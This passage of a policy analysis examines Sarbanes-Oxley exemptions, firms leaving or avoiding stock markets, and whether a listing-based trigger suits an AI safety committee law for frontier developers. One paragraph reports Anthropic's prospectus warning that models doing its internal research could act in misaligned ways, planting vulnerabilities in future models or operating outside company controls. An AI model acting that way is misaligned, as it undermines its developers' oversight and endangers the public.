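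Spending inside the company also takes a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million a year on Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, not counting auditors' fees. Those with revenue above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. A million dollars is 0.1% of revenue for a company at the bottom of the first group, while $1.8 million is less than 0.02% for any company in the second. Total audit fees followed the same pattern in the Act's early years. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported an earlier GAO finding that the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at those worth over $1 billion.

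Allen and Lewis-Western (2025), two academics who study financial regulation, told a House subcommittee that the exemptions use a size test meant to reduce direct costs, but that important indirect costs can arise at companies of any size. If so, a size threshold exempts some companies that don't need relief and excludes some that do.

### The case against it

Opponents argue that the exemptions remove a check where accounts are least reliable. Exempt companies report weak controls far more often. According to the SEC, managers judged their own controls ineffective at about 42% of non-accelerated filers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 16% of accelerated filers and 5% of large accelerated filers. The problems also last longer. Among companies with ineffective controls in 2024, 69% of non-accelerated filers had also reported ineffective controls in each of the three previous years, compared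 with 30% of accelerated filers and 11% of large ones.

Much of this difference probably comes from smaller companies having fewer staff, rather than from attestation. A company with three people in its accounts department cannot easily have one person make payments and another record them, whether or not an auditor tests the arrangement.

Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are a more direct measure of misreporting. For 2021 to 2023, excluding emerging growth companies, the SEC found that an average of 5.4% of non-accelerated filers and 4.8% of accelerated filers had to correct a material error. The gap is small, even though most non-accelerated filers lack attestation and accelerated filers have it. Between 2014 and 2016, non-accelerated filers had a slightly lower rate than accelerated filers, 2.5% against 2.7%.

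Both comparisons may be biased in favor of the exempt companies. Companies restate only the errors that somebody finds, and an auditor who tests the controls is likely to find more. Many non-accelerated filers also have little or no revenue, so their accounts are simple. When the SEC looked only at low-revenue companies in 2020, those subject to attestation had fewer restatements than those without it.

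Emerging growth companies have the worst record, with an average of 14.7% restating for a material error in 2021 to 2023. An unusual event inflated that figure. In 2021, SEC staff questioned how special purpose acquisition companies (shells that list in order to buy a private business) accounted for certain securities, and a great many of these shells then restated. But the 2023 rate was still 7.9%, the highest of any class. Emerging growth companies are generally younger than the others, which may explain part of the difference.

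Attestation also often misses weak controls. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that restated their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls at 34% of them, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. At the other 66%, the auditor had approved the controls and revised that opinion only after the company disclosed the problem.

On this evidence, attestation improves the reliability of accounts, but only moderately, and its cost is a heavy burden for the smallest companies. This supports exempting a company with a $30 million float much more strongly than exempting one with a $1.5 billion float, which can spread an extra few hundred thousand dollars over a far larger business. The SEC answers that nearly all of the market's value would remain covered. Georgiev replies that existing disclosure law protects investors company by company, and that a shareholder in one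 exempt company gains nothing from good controls at Apple.

The same disagreement would arise over a size exemption from a safety committee law, but the market-value argument would be weaker. Losses from false accounts fall mostly on the company's own investors and are roughly limited to what they invested, whereas a dangerous model could harm people with no connection to the developer, and neither the developer's public float nor its revenue would limit that harm.

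### Bunching below a threshold

An exemption that ends at a fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay below it. If many do, there will be unusually many companies just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. Economists call this bunching and use it to estimate how much a rule costs.

Suppose that without the rule, 100 companies would have a float between $70 million and $75 million, and another 100 between $75 million and $80 million. Researchers can estimate these numbers from the years before the rule, or by drawing a smooth curve through the counts of companies further from the threshold. If they find 130 companies in the lower band and 70 in the upper one after the rule takes effect, the bunching is the 30 extra companies in the lower band.

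There would normally be 20 companies in each $1 million range of float, so the 30 that moved would have filled the range from $75 million to $76.5 million. The largest of them gave up $1.5 million of float to avoid the rule, and a slightly larger company decided this was not worthwhile. If giving up that much float costs the borderline company's owners $300,000, for instance in profitable projects it did not pursue, then the rule must also cost them about $300,000.

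The estimate is weak because researchers can't directly observe that last figure, the cost of reducing the float. If the company could reduce its float by $1.5 million for only $30,000, researchers would infer from the same 30 companies that the rule costs $30,000. More bunching indicates a heavier burden only if the cost of adjusting stays the same. *The Costs of Firm Growth*, a study of size-based taxes and regulations, states this condition explicitly.

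In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2022), Ewens, Xiao and Xu applied the method to several disclosure and governance rules that apply once a company reaches a given public float. They found significant bunching and estimated the rules' total cost at 4.1% of the median public company's market value, or about $20 million for a company worth $500 million. The 2024 version concentrates on three thresholds, and its cost estimates start at 1.2% for a single rule. These costs affected decisions to go public more than decisions to leave the market, but they explained only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies.

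Evidence at the $75 million line suggests a smaller burden. Companies did not detectably bunch there between 1993 and 2002, before section 404 existed. Modest bunching appeared after 2003 but had almost vanished in 2010 to 2015. This timing is consistent with the fall in audit costs after 2007. But holding down float may also have become harder or less attractive for other reasons, in which case the rule could still have been expensive.

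Companies can hold down their float in several ways. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) compared companies that had reason to stay below $75 million with a control group. The companies near the threshold invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also released more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to lower the share price. Companies can also change their mix of debt and equity, according to Columbia Business School's account of the work by Ewens and colleagues.

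Some of these responses harm the people the law was meant to protect. A company that turns down a good project to keep its float at $74 million makes its shareholders poorer and leaves them without the auditor's opinion. A company that buys back shares from outsiders may give insiders more control of the board.

### Companies manage what the law measures

When a law applies to companies above a certain public float, companies manage their float to stay below the threshold. When it applies to companies listed on a stock exchange, they have a reason to leave the exchange or never list. A revenue threshold in an AI law would likewise encourage developers to delay income or book it elsewhere. How far companies go depends on how much it costs to comply and how much it costs to avoid coverage.

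How size is measured affects that second cost. At present a company's class can depend on its share price on one known day, so an announcement that lowers the price that day, by accident or by design, may be enough to keep it exempt. The SEC's proposal would average the price over ten trading days and require the company to be above the threshold two years running before it lost the exemption. The SEC proposed this to stop brief market swings from changing a company's status, but it would also make deliberate avoidance harder, because a company would have to depress its float for longer, probably by making real changes to its business.

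Another option is to add fewer duties at the threshold. Companies just under $75 million already had to have audited accounts and, if listed, an independent audit committee, so crossing the threshold added only one duty. An AI law could require every developer above a low threshold to report its safety tests, and require an independent committee only from larger developers. A developer that deliberately stayed just below the upper threshold would still have to report its tests.

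Avoidance would be harder to detect among AI developers than among public companies. Bunching just below a threshold is visible in securities data because thousands of companies report their float every year. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, so two or three could fall just below a threshold by chance, and an agency would need their internal planning records to tell whether they had done so deliberately.

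## Leaving the stock market, or never joining it

A company can avoid a rule for listed companies by giving up its listing, or by never having one. After 2002, critics of Sarbanes-Oxley argued that the Act was causing both. Economists have since tested this claim by studying buyouts, foreign listings and the total number of public companies. Their results often seem to conflict, partly because they used similar names for different company responses.

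| Response | Outside shareholders | Trading afterwards | Reports to the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going private | A buyer pays them for their shares | None | End, unless the company has registered bonds |
| Going dark | Most keep their shares | Over the counter, with little regulation | End |
| Foreign company leaving a US exchange | They keep their shares | On the home exchange | End only if the company also deregisters |
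| Staying private | The company never sells shares to the public | Occasional private sales | Never begin, while the company stays under the shareholder limits |

### Going private

A company usually goes private through a buyout, in which a private equity fund, or the company's managers with outside backing, buys all the shares, often with borrowed money. The company then ends its SEC registration. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 was one of the largest buyouts. Twitter, by then renamed X, returned to the stock market in June 2026 as part of SpaceX.

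Buyouts became more common soon after the Act. *The Cost of SOX* (Carney, 2005) counted 59 going-private filings in 2002 and 101 in 2003. *The Sarbanes-Oxley act and firms' going-private decisions* (Engel, Hayes and Wang, 2007) studied companies that went private between 1998 and May 2005 and found that the quarterly number rose after the Act passed. But comparing one country before and after a law can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes at the time. In 2002 and 2003, private equity money was plentiful and share prices were low after the dot-com collapse, which would have encouraged buyouts even without a new law.

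The increase also depends on what counts as going private. Engel and colleagues used the SEC's definition, which includes some companies that reduced their number of shareholders but whose shares kept trading. Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, classed 68 companies of that kind separately as going dark. They found no rise after the Act among the 436 companies that had gone fully private.

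Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley (2009), in *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, used foreign companies as a control. They recorded whether the buyer was public or private in takeovers of public companies in the United States and 17 other countries from 2000 to 2004, roughly 2,700 after exclusions. Only a public buyer must keep the acquired business in compliance with the Act. If the Act was driving companies off the market, private buyers' share of American takeovers should have risen after it passed in July 2002, relative to any change abroad.

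Private buyers' share of small American targets rose 14 percentage points, from 40% to 54%, while their share abroad rose one point, from 45% to 46%. Worldwide conditions do not explain the 13-point difference. The difference falls to 7 points when the comparison is limited to Canada and western Europe, where the share rose from 53% to 60%. The full statistical model, which adjusts for share prices, industry and country, still gave a strong result for this narrower comparison.

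"Small" in this study meant the bottom quarter of companies on each exchange by market value, with an average cut-off of about $18 million. Kamar and colleagues found no effect on larger companies. The estimated chance that a small American target would go to a private buyer rose from 39% to 64% in the first year, but the effect then disappeared. The researchers think the companies least suited to the new rules left quickly, before the most expensive rules applied. The SEC was still postponing section 404 for companies of this size, so their owners were probably reacting to costs they expected but had not yet paid.

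American courts, exchanges and investors all became stricter with public companies after the scandals, and the foreign comparison counts the effects of those changes as part of the effect of Sarbanes-Oxley. The comparison also covers only companies that found a buyer.

### Buyouts that stayed under the Act

A company can still be subject to Sarbanes-Oxley after a buyout. Many buyers raise part of the price with high-yield bonds, and registering those bonds makes the company an issuer again for a time. *Going Private but Staying Public* (Bartlett 2009) uses this to test whether buyers wanted to escape the Act. If they did, they should have moved after 2002 from registered bonds to other kinds of debt, which were widely available.

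Bartlett examined 468 buyouts over the eight years around the Act and found no significant change in the overall use of high-yield bonds. Their use fell slightly in small and medium-sized deals but rose significantly in large ones. Buyers who used these bonds in large deals stayed subject to the Act when they could have avoided it, so escaping its costs can hardly have been their main motive. The test is less informative about the smallest companies because, as Kamar and colleagues point out, buyouts of companies with average assets of about $46 million almost never used public debt, before or after the Act.

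The test also has little bearing on board rules, since registered but unlisted bonds do not bring a company under the audit committee rule. A buyer who objected only to independent audit committees could still have registered the bonds. *In the Twilight Zone* (Nowak, Terry and Chou, 2004) does describe buyers working around another rule, the ban on loans to executives. Managers in a buyout often paid for their shares with a promissory note to the company, and many deals added a holding company partly to keep that arrangement legal.

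A large company can also avoid SEC reporting altogether. When Michael Dell and a private equity firm bought the computer maker Dell in 2013, the company sold its bonds only to large institutions, on terms that never required registration. Fortune's *Dell takes its privacy very seriously* (2014) found that Dell had published no financial statements since the buyout.

### Going dark

A company goes dark by leaving its exchange, if it has a listing, and filing a short form with the SEC to end its registration. The main condition is that it has fewer than 300 shareholders of record. Most investors hold shares through a broker or bank, and the SEC counts that institution as one holder however many customers it represents, so a company with thousands of actual owners can qualify.

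A company with too many holders to deregister can reduce the number through a reverse split. Suppose it has 450 holders of record, 200 of whom own fewer than 1,000 shares each. It replaces every 1,000 old shares with one new share and pays cash to anyone left with only a fraction of a share. This removes the 200 small holders and leaves 250, few enough for the company to deregister. A majority of shareholders must approve the split, and the company must make a special SEC filing that includes an independent opinion on whether the price is fair. A company that already has fewer than 300 holders can deregister without the vote or the special filing.

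The number of companies going dark rose sharply after the Act, from 67 in 2002 to 198 in 2003, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does Sarbanes-Oxley Hurt Shareholders and Hide Poor Management?* The article gave the example of Niagara Corp., a steel manufacturer that announced its decision in April 2004, minutes after reporting healthy growth in sales and earnings.

Leuz and colleagues compared 484 companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004 with 2,061 others that had few enough holders to deregister but kept reporting. After allowing for share prices, new listings and the general trend, they estimated that about ten more companies a month went dark after the Act than otherwise would have. The number rose after the SEC proposed its rules for section 404 in October 2002, and fell after it gave companies more time in February 2004. The dot-com collapse is unlikely to explain this pattern,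 because technology and bankrupt companies made up only a small part of the companies that went dark, and their share was much the same before and after the Act.

Managers usually said they wanted to save money, which was plausible for many companies. Companies that went dark were smaller than the comparison group, had weaker recent share returns and were closer to financial distress. Marosi and Massoud (2007), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, also found that regulatory compliance costs helped drive the decision. But their results and those of Leuz and colleagues suggest that some insiders also wanted less scrutiny. Companies were more likely to go dark if they had fewer independent directors or no institutional investors. After 2002, financial distress became a weaker predictor, while spare cash that insiders could misuse became a stronger one. Few of the companies published even inexpensive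 financial information on their websites afterwards.

Share prices fell by about 10% on average over the roughly two weeks around the announcement. Part of that fall may reflect what investors inferred about the company's prospects, since a business that expects to need new investors would normally keep reporting. Prices fell less when the company had to make the special SEC filing, which suggests that investors also worried about how insiders would treat them.

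This is the best evidence that Sarbanes-Oxley caused companies to leave. Its main weakness is that every company in the comparison group was also subject to the Act, so the estimate relies on timing and statistical controls. The evidence also comes from very small companies, and a business with a few hundred shareholders of record and little need for new capital loses much less by going dark than a large one would.

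### Foreign companies and US exchanges

A foreign company listed in both New York and its home country can give up the New York listing and still have its shares traded at home. It therefore loses much less by leaving than an American company would, which makes foreign companies a useful test of whether the Act made US listings less attractive.

*Regulation and Bonding* (Piotroski and Srinivasan, 2008) examined foreign companies that listed in the United States or the United Kingdom between June 1995 and June 2006. London offered investors comparable protection without Sarbanes-Oxley. The study found that the Act did not reduce large companies' preference for US exchanges over London's main market, but that small companies choosing between Nasdaq and London's Alternative Investment Market (AIM), a lightly regulated exchange for growing businesses, became less likely to choose Nasdaq.

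They then used listing choices from before the Act to predict where later companies would have listed. Nearly half of the shift from the US towards London came from a change in the kinds of company seeking a foreign listing. The companies that seemed to avoid the US because of the new conditions were mostly small, had lower profits and came from developed countries. Together they were worth about $36.5 billion. Another group, worth about $24.6 billion, listed in the US despite being predicted to choose London. Most were large companies from emerging markets, which may have valued stricter American rules as a way to reassure investors.

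The study covers only companies that listed in one of the two countries, so it misses any that gave up on a foreign listing entirely. Piotroski and Srinivasan also caution that other events at the time may have affected where companies chose to list. They controlled for the rapid growth of AIM, but its effect is difficult to separate completely from that of the Act.

Foreign companies already listed in the US could delist easily, but they could deregister and stop reporting to the SEC only if they had fewer than 300 US-resident shareholders. In March 2007, the SEC adopted Rule 12h-6, which lets a foreign company deregister if, broadly, US trading makes up no more than 5% of worldwide trading in its shares. More exchange-listed foreign companies deregistered in 2007 and 2008 than in the previous five years.

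*Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2010) compared 141 foreign companies that deregistered between 2002 and 2008 with those that stayed. The companies that left had less need for outside money, and on average they were returning cash to investors while the others were raising it. Companies whose shares had reacted worst to the passage of Sarbanes-Oxley were no more likely to leave, which suggests that the Act's costs were not the main reason for leaving.

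Some evidence points the other way. Companies the Act had hurt most gained more when the SEC made leaving easier. Several companies that left, including British Airways and Bayer, could well have needed outside finance later. Another study cited by Doidge and colleagues concluded that foreign companies with weak governance left to avoid the Act's board and oversight requirements, rather than its costs. But it covered only the years before Rule 12h-6, when the companies able to leave were much smaller. The median company that left under the rule had 19 times the assets of the median company that left before it.

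### The longer decline in listings

The number of American companies listed on US exchanges fell from 8,025 in 1996 to 4,102 in 2012. The decline began six years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the Act could not have started it. In *The U.S. listing gap*, Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2015) compared the US with other countries and found that it had far fewer listed companies than expected given its wealth and investor protection. They ruled out the reforms of the early 2000s as the explanation.

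About 54% of the shortfall came from a lack of new listings and 46% from an unusually high number of departures. Most of the 8,327 companies that left US exchanges between 1997 and 2012 did so through mergers (4,957). Many others failed to meet exchange rules, such as the minimum share price. Stulz acknowledges in *Understanding the US Listing Gap* that voluntary delistings increased after the Act, but he calculates that there were far too few to account for the decline.

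The merger figures include some companies that went private, because a buyout by a private equity fund counts as a merger. Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues (2025), in *Are there too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?*, found that private investment vehicles, as opposed to operating businesses, made more than 20% of all acquisitions of listed companies in almost every year after 2003. The small number of voluntary delistings therefore understates how many companies left for private ownership. But not all those buyouts can be attributed to the Act, since Bartlett found that buyers in the large deals made no effort to escape it.

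The same study counted 4,315 listed companies in 2023, slightly more than in 2012. Their average market value was $11.35 billion, up from $2.05 billion in 1996 (in 2023 dollars). The market had lost many of its small companies, and new ones had not replaced them.

The best-supported findings all concern small companies. Sarbanes-Oxley made some of them go dark, probably hastened the sale of others to private buyers in its first year, and deterred some small foreign companies from listing on Nasdaq. There is little evidence that it drove large companies out of the stock market. These studies measure the Act as a whole, so they cannot show how much of the effect came from the audit committee rule. Kamar and colleagues cite one study with evidence on boards, Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2007), which found that around the Act's passage, small companies without independent boards had worse share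 returns than small companies with them, while the reverse was true among large companies. A rule about directors may therefore have burdened small companies apart from the rest of the Act.

### How large companies stay private

Large companies have mostly avoided the listed-company rules by putting off a listing. Two legal changes made this easier by helping private companies raise more money and letting them have more shareholders.

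The first came in the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996. Previously, a start-up selling shares privately to investors in several states might have had to satisfy each state's securities regulator. The act removed most of those state requirements for private sales. It also let private investment funds accept more than 100 investors without registering as investment companies, as long as they were all very wealthy individuals or large institutions. Funds could then grow and make larger investments.

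Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa examined the law's effects in *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs* (2020). They compared late-stage start-ups, which usually raise money from investors in many states, with early-stage ones, which depend less on distant investors. After 1996, late-stage companies found it easier to raise money outside their home states. Ewens and Farre-Mensa concluded that the law had increased the supply of private capital and helped start-ups grow to a size that few private companies used to reach. They also argued that founders, who often prefer to keep control, had gained bargaining power over investors and were using it to stay private longer.

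Their explanation fits the timing of the decline in listings better than Sarbanes-Oxley does. But they describe the 1996 law as one of several causes, and it took effect during the dot-com boom, when venture capital was growing quickly anyway.

The second change allowed companies to have more shareholders before they had to register. From 1964, section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act required a company to register once it had 500 holders of record and assets above a minimum. Growing technology companies had trouble staying under the shareholder limit because they paid staff partly in shares and options. In the JOBS Act of 2012, Congress raised the main limit to the present 2,000 and excluded employees paid in shares from the count.

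For a company with a large staff, the exclusion can matter more than the higher limit. A private company with 3,000 employee shareholders, 40 venture capital funds and 200 wealthy individuals would have had 3,240 holders under the old law, more than six times the limit. Under the new law it would have 240, and paying another 10,000 employees in shares would not bring it any closer to registration.

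Pooled investment vehicles reduce the count further, because each normally counts as one holder. Some exist only to buy a single start-up's shares. SEC rules require a company to count the people behind a vehicle if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the arrangement is mainly meant to avoid section 12(g). A vehicle that also has an ordinary investment purpose is harder to challenge.

Employees eventually want cash for their shares, and this used to be a strong reason to go public. Large private companies now arrange for staff to sell shares to investors the company has approved. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Such a sale can move shares from employees who were not counted as holders to investors who are. But if the buyers are a few large funds, it adds only a few holders.

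Some regulators have worried about how much of the economy now escapes public reporting. In October 2021, Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, warned that "a burgeoning portion of the US economy itself is going dark", as quoted in an article from Chicago Booth. She used "going dark" loosely, since most of the companies she had in mind had never reported to the SEC.

### Google, Facebook and OpenAI

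Google passed the old limit of 500 holders during 2003, largely because it had given options to many employees. It then had 120 days from the end of the year to register, and it filed for its public offering on the last day, 29 April 2004. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, told investors that the deadline had sped up their decision. Google would soon have had to publish its accounts whether or not it sold shares, so staying private had lost much of its appeal.

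Facebook had more help from the SEC, which agreed in 2008 that the company did not need to register the share awards it had promised to employees. But its shares were being traded on private platforms, and each new buyer could increase the number of holders. In January 2011, the bank Goldman Sachs planned a vehicle for its wealthy clients to invest in Facebook. Critics asked whether the SEC would count the vehicle as a single holder, and Goldman later withdrew the offer from American clients, citing intense media attention. Facebook told prospective investors that it expected to pass 500 holders that year and would have to start reporting by the end of April 2012.

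Facebook filed for a public offering in February 2012 and listed in May. President Obama signed the JOBS Act on 5 April, too late to affect the company's decision to go public. Facebook might have gone public in 2012 anyway, since the offering raised $16 billion, but the new law would have let it wait.

OpenAI has been able to choose when to list. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that when the company announced its confidential draft registration in June 2026, it had not decided on the timing and was still considering the advantages of remaining private. The reasons reported since then for its delay do not include a limit on shareholders or the cost of Sarbanes-Oxley.

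The first reported reason for OpenAI's possible delay in going public was price. At the end of June, Dina (2026) wrote in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In August, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would be public in 2027, or sooner if it kept growing fast, and that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). That private fundraising was one and a half times the size of Anthropic's record public offering in November. When Friar spoke, OpenAI's losses were widening, Anthropic had just overtaken it on quarterly revenue, and investors wanted a clearer view of its finances.

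In September, Altman gave safety as the reason for delaying OpenAI's IPO. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, linked his comments to growing public fears of an AI catastrophe. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) also reported that the company was prioritizing safety. Garfinkle quoted Altman calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reported that he told Fortune OpenAI would not rush.

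Safety may well have influenced the final decision, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because Friar had already told staff to expect a listing in 2027. Price probably still mattered. In September, OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had cut both targets because investors were less interested than it had hoped, EconoTimes reported, and it had not completed even the smaller fundraising. Private capital has let OpenAI postpone its listing, but only while investors will supply it on terms the company accepts.

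## Whether a rule tied to stock listing would be enough for frontier AI

The argument against using a stock exchange listing as the trigger for a safety committee law runs as follows:

1. A coverage trigger should pick out the companies that can cause the harm the law addresses.
2. A listing picks out companies with outside investors to protect.
3. The harm from a frontier model falls on the public, whoever owns the developer.
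4. A listing is therefore the wrong trigger.

The conclusion is broadly right, although its premises are weaker than they look. Supporters of a rule tied to stock listing can also point out that it would cover most leading US developers today and rely on existing regulators.

### How well the premises hold up

A law's trigger can be a rough proxy for the harm, and laws often use such proxies because they are easy to check. A minimum driving age excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults, but a police officer can check a driver's age in seconds. A stock listing is just as easy to check, since nobody disputes that Meta trades on Nasdaq.

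Knowing only that a company is listed, though, tells us very little about whether it trains frontier models. The United States had about 4,300 listed companies in 2023, and only a handful of them trained such models. A sensible law would cover listed companies that develop frontier models, so its drafters would have to define a frontier developer anyway. With that definition in place, the listing condition's only effect would be to exempt unlisted frontier developers. Its supporters therefore need some other reason for including it.

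A listing is also a less reliable sign than it used to be that a company has outside investors. Georgiev, summarising his research in *The Breakdown of the Public–Private Divide in Securities Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), describes two hypothetical companies with the same business, size and number of shareholders. The public company must publish its results and have board committees whose members meet strict requirements. The other raised its money privately and has to do neither, even though an ordinary saver may own both through the same retirement plan.

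Langevoort and Thompson (2013), in *“Publicness” in Contemporary Securities Regulation After the JOBS Act*, suspect that part of securities regulation is an effort to make large, powerful businesses accountable to society, with only a loose connection to investor protection. If so, a safety committee would be less out of place among the rules for public companies than if they served only investors. But their reasoning supports a trigger other than listing, because they would reserve the full set of public-company duties for companies with a large "societal footprint" and give smaller public companies a lighter version. A frontier developer can have a very large footprint without being listed.

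The premise about who suffers the harm is the strongest of the three. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The public would bear any damage that the company and its insurers could not pay for.

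A defender of the listing trigger could reply that public ownership makes the harm more likely, because shareholders may press for quarterly growth and tempt a developer to release a model too early. Sam Altman's remark that safety made this a bad moment for OpenAI to go public is consistent with that worry. But a private developer faces much the same temptation if its next fundraising depends on keeping up with its rivals.

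### Coverage, enforcement and the need for capital

A board mandate that applied only to listed companies would today cover all of the best-known US frontier AI developers except OpenAI, which is still private. In May 2026 it would not have covered OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, although all three were already selling frontier models.

Companies usually stay private for years before listing. Georgiev reports that the typical technology company went public at 7.8 years old between 1980 and 2011, and at 11 years old after 2012. Anthropic took less than six years, but for more than three of those years it sold its Claude models as a private company.

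A developer without customers may also be able to cause harm. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour in that internal work could introduce vulnerabilities into future models or lead to models operating outside the company's controls. A private laboratory that had not yet released anything would face the same risk.

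A rule that covers only listed developers could also weaken the safety committees at those companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, because a slowdown has to apply across the industry. Management would make a similar argument to the directors on a safety committee, saying that if OpenAI could release an equally dangerous model the following week, holding back Anthropic's would cost a great deal of money and might not protect anyone.

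Enforcement is a better reason to rely on listings. The exchanges already check whether audit committees exist and whether their members are independent, and the SEC oversees the exchanges. A new AI regulator would need years to build up the same experience. But an exchange's final penalty is to delist the company. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, delisting at least warns investors and makes the shares harder to sell. If a safety law applied only to listed companies, delisting would free the developer from it, and the developer could keep its models without a safety committee. Congress could avoid this by having the exchanges supervise listed developers and giving another agency authority over all developers, listed or not, but then the law would no longer depend on listing.

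Supporters might also expect the remaining private developers to list eventually because they need so much money. OpenAI's fundraising is some evidence for this. It reportedly raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), after first seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). For the same $11 billion, existing owners would have given up about 0.79% of the company at the higher valuation instead of 0.88%, a difference worth roughly $1.2 billion.

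But private markets can still supply enormous sums. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Investment Markets*, private companies in the United States raised $840 billion in the year to June 2025, or 36% of all the capital raised by companies. Anthropic still had cash when it listed. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion before the offering and had $131 billion left, although it had also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing. The need for capital may well lead OpenAI to list in 2027, but the timing is not fixed, and a safety law should not have to wait for the listing.

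### Whether a developer would leave the market to avoid a committee

Studies of Sarbanes-Oxley found that some small companies left the stock market but large ones mostly stayed. This seems reassuring, because the listed AI developers are among the largest companies in the world. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and SpaceX was then worth about $1.95 trillion. Buying half of Anthropic's shares at that price would cost about $875 billion, which is about twenty times what Elon Musk paid for Twitter and more than any private equity fund could raise.

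A company can escape a listing rule more cheaply by moving its shares to the over-the-counter market, where it would still report to the SEC. But its shares would be harder to trade, many funds could not hold them, and raising tens of billions of dollars from the public would be much harder. A developer with Anthropic's computing commitments could hardly give up that access to capital just to avoid the cost of a committee.

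That cost is small, by a rough calculation. Suppose a safety committee with well-paid directors, its own staff and outside testers costs $50 million a year, far more than the about $1.8 million very large companies spend on Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, excluding auditors' fees. The committee's cost would be about 0.06% of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in its public offering. If private investors demanded an annual return just 0.1 percentage points higher than public investors did, raising the same money privately would cost an extra $81 million a year, more than the committee.

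The calculation changes if the committee can stop a profitable product. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If a new model would bring in 25% of that and the committee delayed it for three months, the company would lose $4.2 billion in revenue, partly offset by lower computing bills, and some customers might move permanently to a rival. If the chance of such a delay is one in five each year, the expected annual loss is $840 million, or about 1% of the money raised in the offering. Staying private could then be cheaper even if private capital cost slightly more.

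These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the benefits. A committee that stopped a disastrous release could save the company from ruin, and investors might pay more for shares in a developer with a credible committee. Some large companies from emerging markets seem to have chosen New York over London because strict rules reassured investors. Still, Sarbanes-Oxley did not let audit committees halt sales of a company's main product, so the exit studies provide little evidence about how companies would react to that power.

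The more relevant finding is that companies that went dark tended to have fewer independent directors, and some of their insiders apparently wanted less scrutiny. An executive may object to a safety committee for the same reason, even if the committee costs the company almost nothing. At SpaceX, the committee would restrict Musk's decisions as chief executive, and he chooses most of the directors who would consider whether to leave the exchange.

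Staying private is much easier for a developer than delisting. A private developer only has to keep raising money as it already does, while a listed one that leaves the exchange angers its shareholders and gives up a market it uses. If a rule tied to listing discouraged any developer from going public, it would most likely be OpenAI or a younger company, and the studies that count companies leaving the exchange would not have detected that effect.

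A rule that reaches most companies is also less useful when there are few of them. If 1% of listed companies delist to avoid an audit rule, the other 99% still have reliable auditors. But there are only about a dozen frontier developers, and one that stayed private to avoid a safety committee might have the most dangerous model.

### Registering very large private companies

Congress could narrow the gap by making very large private companies register with the SEC. Senator Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, proposed this in the U.S. Senate's *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act* (2022). His bill would have added two new tests to section 12(g), which currently looks at a company's assets and number of shareholders. A company would have had to register if it met either of them:

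- a valuation above $700 million, not counting shares held by affiliates; or
- revenue above $5 billion and at least 5,000 employees, counting independent contractors.

The SEC could have used private share sales or certified financial statements to value a company with no public share price. A company that registered because of its valuation could have deregistered only after its value fell below $250 million, and only with the SEC's permission. This would have made it much harder than it is now for a company to stop reporting publicly.

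The bill died in the Senate after a committee hearing in December 2022, according to LegiScan's *Private Markets Transparency and Accountability Act* (2022). The House has since moved in the opposite direction by passing the INVEST Act, a package meant to help companies raise capital.

Reed's valuation test would require OpenAI to register even if affiliates held most of its shares, because 1% of the company is worth about $12.5 billion. OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts and a description of its main risks. Anthropic's prospectus suggests how useful such disclosure could be, since about 94 of its roughly 300 pages deal with risks to the business, according to Nolan. Registration would also make OpenAI an issuer under Sarbanes-Oxley and protect employees who reported suspected fraud.

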